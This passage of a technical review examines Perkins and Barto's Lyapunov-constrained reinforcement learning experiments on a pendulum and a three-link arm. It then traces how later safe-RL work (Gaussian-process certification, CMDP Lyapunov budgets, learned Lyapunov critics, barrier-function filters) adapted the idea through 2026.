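We can learn little about the descent requirement from this pair of experiments. The disturbances bring the pendulum back to the upright region with probability 1 under any controller, so both agents had the same formal guarantee. The agent in Experiment 5 performed better at the start because its designers had already solved the swing-up problem.

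### Moving the robot arm

The arm in Experiments 7 to 10 has three links, each of length one and mass one. It starts at rest in one of nine postures and must come to rest fully extended and horizontal. The cost of one second of control is

$$\int_0^1 \left(\|\Theta(t)\|^2 + \|\tau(t)-\tau_0\|^2\right)dt,$$

where $\Theta$ is the list of joint angles, all zero at the target, $\tau$ is the list of motor torques, and $\tau_0$ is the torque that holds the arm still at the target. The agent pays for being away from the target and for any torque that differs from $\tau_0$. Each run had 1,000 rounds. A round consisted of nine learning trials and then nine test trials, one from each starting posture in the test trials, and a trial ended after 250 seconds if the arm had not reached the target.

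In Experiments 7 and 9, the agent chose among $A_1$ and the four other controllers, subject to the fallback rule, which switches to $A_1$ whenever another controller fails to lower $L_{\text{arm}}$ fast enough. In Experiments 8 and 10, the agent had the same five controllers without the rule. Experiments 9 and 10 added random disturbances to the joint positions.

Every agent had engineered controllers. In pilot experiments, reaching the target with a small set of constant torques had proved virtually impossible, though Perkins and Barto acknowledge that an algorithm designed for continuous actions might succeed.

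| | Exp. 7: descent required | Exp. 8: not required | Exp. 9: descent required, noise | Exp. 10: not required, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, learning trials in first ten rounds | 478 | 806 | 491 | 862 |
| Mean cost, test trials in first ten rounds | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| Mean cost, learning trials in last 100 rounds | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Mean cost, test trials in last 100 rounds | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
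| Worst single learning trial | 2,525 | 7,920 | 2,814 | 7,424 |
| Worst single test trial | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |

Used alone, $A_1$ has a cost of 434 without noise and 448 with it. The constrained agents started close to these figures and ended more than a quarter below them. The unconstrained agents ended lower still, so the constraint raised the final test cost by 13% without noise and 6% with it. As in Experiments 1 and 4, which agents had the lower cost depended on exploration. In the last learning trials, the constrained agents had lower costs than the unconstrained agents, by 20% without noise and 24% with it.

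The large differences in the early test averages are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval around 2,219 is ± 1,900, so its lower end is below the constrained agent's 445. The interval around 1,168 is ± 950 and has the same problem. A few disastrous trials probably dominate both averages. The early learning trials are much stronger evidence, with costs of 806 ± 19 and 478 ± 7 without noise.

The worst test trial in Experiment 8 had a total cost of 244,510, about a hundred times that of the worst in Experiment 7. Over the full 250 seconds, that averages about 978 per second. The joint angles can contribute at most about 30 of that, because each joint can be at most half a circle from its target position. The rest must come from torques far from $\tau_0$. The arm most likely stayed in a wrong posture until time ran out. Two of the controllers move it to folded postures. An agent that keeps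 choosing one of those controllers will never reach the target, but the fallback rule makes this failure impossible.

The ratio therefore depends on the time limit. If the arm was stuck, a limit of 500 seconds would have roughly doubled the ratio. The noise could not free a stuck arm, because it is proportional to joint velocity and is zero when the arm is still. This may explain why the worst trials in Experiments 8 and 10 had almost the same cost.

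Experiments 7 and 8 test the descent requirement more cleanly than Experiments 1 and 2, because both agents had five actions built from the same controllers and only the fallback rule differed. The result supports Perkins and Barto's claim that well-designed actions alone do not prevent the worst trials. It would also have been useful to test an agent limited to the three controllers that move the arm to the target. That agent could not have left the arm in either folded posture, so its worst trials would have shown whether the descent requirement does more than keep the arm from settling there.

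### Simulated systems with known equations

All ten experiments used small simulated systems, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the arm. Apart from small numerical errors, the simulators followed the same equations that Perkins and Barto used to design the controllers and prove descent, which is the most favourable case for the constraint.

The guarantees cover any learning algorithm, but the experiments used only Sarsa(λ), so the size of the gains and losses may differ with another learner. Perkins and Barto note that more training or better-tuned learning parameters might have improved the results on the disturbed pendulum.

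The simulations also contained no obstacles, fragile parts or people. Perkins and Barto measured time and cost, which are only indirect measures of safety. They never gave the designer a wrong mass or unknown friction, so the results do not show how large a model error would break the descent guarantee.

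## How later research used and changed the idea, 2003 to 2026

The 2002 method requires the designer to model the system and find a Lyapunov function for it, and both are hard. Most later researchers who took up the idea tried to do one or both from data, and they usually accepted a weaker guarantee in return.

### The first twelve years

Kushwaha and Biron list more than two dozen papers that use Lyapunov functions in RL. The earliest is Perkins and Barto's, and the next dates from 2015. The gap suggests that the idea spread slowly, although Kushwaha and Biron's search was only partly systematic and may have missed some work in between.

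*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which Kushwaha and Biron call the earliest survey of safe RL, leaves out the 2002 paper. It defines the field as learning to maximize return in problems where it is "important to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". The same phrase appears in Perkins and Barto's introduction, within a run of fifteen consecutive matching words. The survey cites two works that Barto wrote with Michael Rosenstein, but nothing by Perkins.

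Part of the wording already appears in García and Fernández's 2012 article, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. They write that it is "important to ensure reasonable system performance", and that researchers "are paying increasing attention" to safety in sequential decision problems, which is close to Perkins and Barto's opening sentence. They don't cite Perkins and Barto there either, and neither article gives a source for the wording.

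The omission also leaves a gap in the survey's classification. García and Fernández describe three ways to guide exploration with outside knowledge: giving the agent initial knowledge, learning from demonstrations and taking a teacher's advice. None of these covers a designer who removes unsafe actions before learning begins.

García and Fernández's own 2012 method starts from a safe but mediocre policy and adds small random changes to its actions. When the agent reaches a state unlike any it has stored, it goes back to the original policy. They tested the method on tasks such as simulated helicopter hovering, and they accept that some failures are inevitable during exploration. Two later methods also start from a safe policy but come with proofs.

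### Learning the dynamics

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Felix Berkenkamp and three colleagues consider a designer who has only a rough model of the system. They object that it is unclear how to find the safe policies that Perkins and Barto's agent switches between. Perkins and Barto had shown how to find them for a pendulum and a robot arm, but only with the exact equations.

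Berkenkamp and colleagues learn the difference between the rough model and the real system with a Gaussian process. For each state and action, this statistical method gives a predicted next state and a margin of error. Their program uses both to compute $L^+(s)$, the highest value that the Lyapunov function could plausibly have one step after state $s$ under the current policy. It then checks a grid of states for the condition

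$$L^+(s) < L(s) - m,$$

where the margin $m$ accounts for the states between grid points. If every grid point in a level set passes, the policy will bring the system from anywhere in that level set to the target without leaving the set on the way. This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$.

The program then looks for actions whose plausible outcomes all lie inside the level set, and tries the one with the most uncertain outcome. The new measurement shrinks the margins of error, so more grid points pass and the level set can grow. Unlike Perkins and Barto's strictest design, the method allows exploratory actions that raise the Lyapunov function, because the current policy can bring the system back from anywhere in the level set.

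The designer still has to supply a policy that works in some small region around the target. The theory also assumes that a Lyapunov function is given. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's expected future cost as that function. If every state except the target has a positive cost, it falls at each step by that step's cost.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright, using a rough model with too little mass and no friction. The certified region had grown after 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. However, they used narrower margins of error than the theory requires. These margins make descent likely at each state separately, but not necessarily at all states at once.

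The grid limits the method more severely. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 points and Perkins and Barto's three-link arm needs a trillion.

### Building a Lyapunov function from a safe policy

In 2018, Chow, Nachum and colleagues objected in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier researchers had made their Lyapunov functions by hand, with no principled way to design one that ensures good performance. They found a way to compute one for a different kind of safety problem.

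In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each state $s$ has a second cost $d(s)$, which might be 1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The agent must keep the expected total of this cost over a trial at or below a limit $d_0$. Chow and colleagues assume that the designer has a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that respects the limit, however inefficient it may be. They define a Lyapunov function as any function $L$ that is never negative, is zero once the trial has ended, and satisfies

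$$d(s) + E_{\pi_B}[L(s')] \le L(s) \quad\text{for every state } s, \qquad L(s_0) \le d_0,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $s_0$ the starting state. $L(s)$ acts as a budget. It must cover the cost of the present state plus the average budget needed from the next state onward.

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state also respects the limit. Applying the inequality repeatedly from the start gives

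$$L(s_0) \ge d(s_0) + E[L(s_1)] \ge d(s_0) + E[d(s_1)] + E[L(s_2)] \ge \dots \ge E\Big[\sum_t d(s_t)\Big].$$

Chow and colleagues assume that every trial ends. $L$ is zero at the end, so only the costs remain on the right. Their expected total is therefore at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most $d_0$. Since $d$ is never negative, the inequality also implies that $L$ never rises on average, which is the supermartingale property that Perkins and Barto left for future work.

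The baseline policy's expected future cost is a valid $L$, but it prevents the agent from taking more risk than the baseline in any state. Chow and colleagues therefore distribute the unused part of the limit over the trial. Suppose the limit is 5 hits and the baseline policy averages 1 hit in a trial of 40 steps. Spreading the remaining 4 hits evenly gives the agent an extra allowance of 0.1 hits per step. The agent finds a better policy within this allowance, makes it the new baseline and repeats the process. If the calculations are exact, every policy in the series stays within the limit and none performs worse than the one before it, though the series may end before reaching the best safe policy.

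Chow and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, which the agent had to cross in as few moves as possible. It could pass through obstacles, but each hit counted toward the limit. When the agent was given the layout and the odds of each move's outcomes, the procedure stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Four algorithms that were more cautious also stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the baseline. The widely used Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for constraint costs to the main objective, usually performed close to the best possible but began to exceed the limit as the obstacles became denser.

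In a second set of tests, the agent learned without a model, using neural networks. It started from a random policy, so the assumption of a safe baseline did not hold. Chow and colleagues report that once the agent had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe too. These tests therefore provide little evidence about safety in the earliest trials, where Perkins and Barto's constraint had made the most difference.

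Even with a safe baseline, the guarantee is weaker than Theorem 1's, which covers every path, because a CMDP limits only an average. An agent that hits nothing in nine trials and 50 obstacles in the tenth meets an average limit of 5 per trial. If $d$ counts crashes that end the trial, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred trials. A limit of zero would rule out crashes, but the designer would need a baseline policy that never crashes.

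The new $L$ also measures risk rather than distance from the goal, so staying within budget does not bring the agent closer to it. Measuring risk does, however, let the method handle hazards unrelated to the goal, such as scattered obstacles.

### Continuous actions and a real robot

The 2018 algorithms choose from a finite list of actions, but a robot's motors accept any torque or speed within a range. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) adapted the approach to such systems with two methods. The first adjusts the policy network's parameters after each update so that the Lyapunov constraint holds on average over sampled states. The second adds a final layer to the network that replaces each proposed action with the nearest action that satisfies an approximate version of the constraint.

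The second approach often learned faster and broke the limit less. It resembles Perkins and Barto's fallback rule, which also checks a proposed action against a Lyapunov function before allowing it. But the second approach makes the smallest correction it can instead of switching to a different controller, and Chow and colleagues credit the idea of a safety layer to a 2018 paper by Dalal and colleagues.

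In simulated locomotion tasks, the Lyapunov-based agents soon brought their constraint costs below the limit. They did less well in a simulated navigation task, where a robot could touch obstacles but had to limit the total energy of its collisions. Every algorithm that Chow and colleagues tried, including their own, settled above the limit. They blame approximation errors, randomness in the task and a limit that was probably too strict.

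They also ran a trained policy on a real robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. It avoided the obstacles, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. The robot wobbled as it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. The test used a policy that was already trained, so it does not show how safely a real robot could learn with the method.

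### Lyapunov functions learned by neural networks

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, dispense with both the designer's function and the model. A neural network learns $L$ from the states that the agent visits, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max(0,-L(s_i)) + \max(0,\dot L(s_i))\Big) + L(0)^2,$$

where the target is at 0 and $\dot L(s)$ is the rate at which $L$ changes. The terms penalise negative values of $L$, increases over time and a nonzero value at the target. Without a model, Chang and Gao estimate $\dot L$ from the change between two successive states. They also penalise the policy whenever an action raises $L$.

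Perkins and Barto fix the Lyapunov function first and then allow any learning algorithm. Chang and Gao reverse this order, so their function has to change each time the policy does. Chang and Gao's penalty discourages bad actions but does not block them, so it does not guarantee safety during training.

A low score on the formula doesn't prove stability either. It covers only sampled states, and even a function that is zero everywhere would score a perfect zero. Chang and Gao acknowledge that they cannot certify their result as a true Lyapunov function, so they rely on a theorem about "almost Lyapunov" functions, which may not decrease at some states. If each connected patch of such states is small enough, a system that starts well inside the region still settles close to the target. Chang and Gao look for these patches by sampling a grid of states, so this check also becomes computationally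 demanding as the number of state variables grows.

Other researchers have kept a hand-made function but allowed for errors in the model. In the 2022 paper *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Westenbroek and colleagues build a control Lyapunov function into the agent's objective. Kushwaha and Biron report that the agent can then learn a stabilising policy while giving less weight to distant costs. This makes sense, because a fall in $L$ already indicates progress. Westenbroek and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot and on the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart.

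### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function brings a system toward a target, but many dangers are places that the system must never enter. Barrier functions address these directly. In Kushwaha and Biron's convention, a barrier function $h$ is negative or zero in safe states and positive in forbidden ones. In discrete time, every action must satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The system may approach the boundary but must slow down as it does so. Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of the middle of its track, so that $h = p^2 - 1$, where $p$ is its position. With $\eta = 0.1$, a cart at 50 centimetres may move up to 7 centimetres farther out in the next step, while a cart at 90 centimetres may move only about 1.

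Kushwaha and Biron use a similar function to illustrate a safety filter, which replaces the agent's action with the nearest one that meets the condition. For a cart driven by a force, a function of position alone is not enough, because the force changes the cart's velocity and a fast cart near the end of the track may be unable to stop in time. A working barrier function would have to include the braking distance.

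Barrier functions remove one restriction of the 2002 method. A robot whose charger is behind a pillar may move away from the charger to get around the pillar, because the barrier condition forbids only the collision. However, the condition doesn't ensure that the robot reaches the charger, since a robot that never moves also satisfies it.

Many researchers combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, and Kushwaha and Biron identify this as the most active area since 2022. The two conditions can conflict, so a common safety filter strictly enforces the barrier condition and allows violations of the Lyapunov condition but penalizes them. This keeps the robot safe, but it may get stuck. Some filters can also relax the barrier condition when no safe action exists, which avoids deadlock but gives up strict safety.

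### The field in 2025 and 2026

Kushwaha and Biron describe a decisive shift since 2017 toward methods that do not need a model of the system. Their list includes six Lyapunov papers from 2025, with tests on simulated quadrotors, boats and electricity microgrids. At least four of the six put the Lyapunov function into the reward or the training loss. Such a term is easy to add to existing algorithms, but the agent can still break the Lyapunov condition if the other rewards are large enough.

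Some recent work has returned to using partly correct models. According to Kushwaha and Biron, Chen and colleagues derive a Lyapunov function for an aircraft or spacecraft from a simplified model of its motion, then use data to bound the difference between the model and its actual motion. This is close to the extension Perkins and Barto proposed in 2002, in which one Lyapunov function would work for a whole class of systems.

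How much of a safety guarantee holds under approximation depends largely on what the method approximates. Perkins and Barto's guarantee holds even when the agent's cost estimates are badly wrong, because their proof covers every allowed action. A strict barrier filter has the same advantage if its model is accurate and a safe action always exists. Berkenkamp and colleagues can use a neural network as the policy because they check it separately, though they rely on the Gaussian process's error estimates being correct. Approximation weakens Chow and colleagues' guarantee more, since they calculate the constraint itself from learned estimates. In the 2019 paper, they claim safety throughout training only if approximation errors are ignored.

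Kushwaha and Biron warn that a learned Lyapunov function may satisfy the Lyapunov conditions only in states like those the agent encountered in training. They count this among the main open problems, along with the need for a safe starting policy and the difficulty of scaling to systems with many state variables.

### Priority and influence

Chow and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Perkins and Barto were the first to study Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, and Kushwaha and Biron call the 2002 paper the earliest such work. Chang and Gao give the same credit to work in which an agent learns to switch between predefined controllers, a description that fits the 2002 paper.

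Perkins and Barto's own account of earlier research contradicts this. They describe the agent in the 1994 robot-navigation work by Singh, Barto and colleagues as mixing the downhill directions of two Lyapunov functions. Perkins and Barto had also published their own approach in 2001, and in the 2002 paper they claim only to have applied an older idea to learning systems. It would be fair to say that they, with Engelbrecht, developed an early general method that works with almost any learning algorithm.

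There is less evidence of direct influence than the citations suggest. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention the paper in one sentence, to point out a limitation, and take their basic stability theorem from a control textbook. Chow and colleagues cite it as a precedent but base their proof on the standard theory of Markov decision processes. Chang and Gao build on more recent work that learns a Lyapunov function alongside the policy. All three groups share with Perkins and Barto the principle that a condition on individual steps can guarantee something about a whole path, but that principle is Lyapunov's, and they could have taken it directly from control theory.

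Kushwaha and Biron classify the Lyapunov methods they review, and place only Perkins and Barto's paper in the class where an agent switches between stabilising controllers. They say that the agent's safety comes from the safety of each controller. This misses the central point of the design, which is that all the controllers lower the same Lyapunov function.
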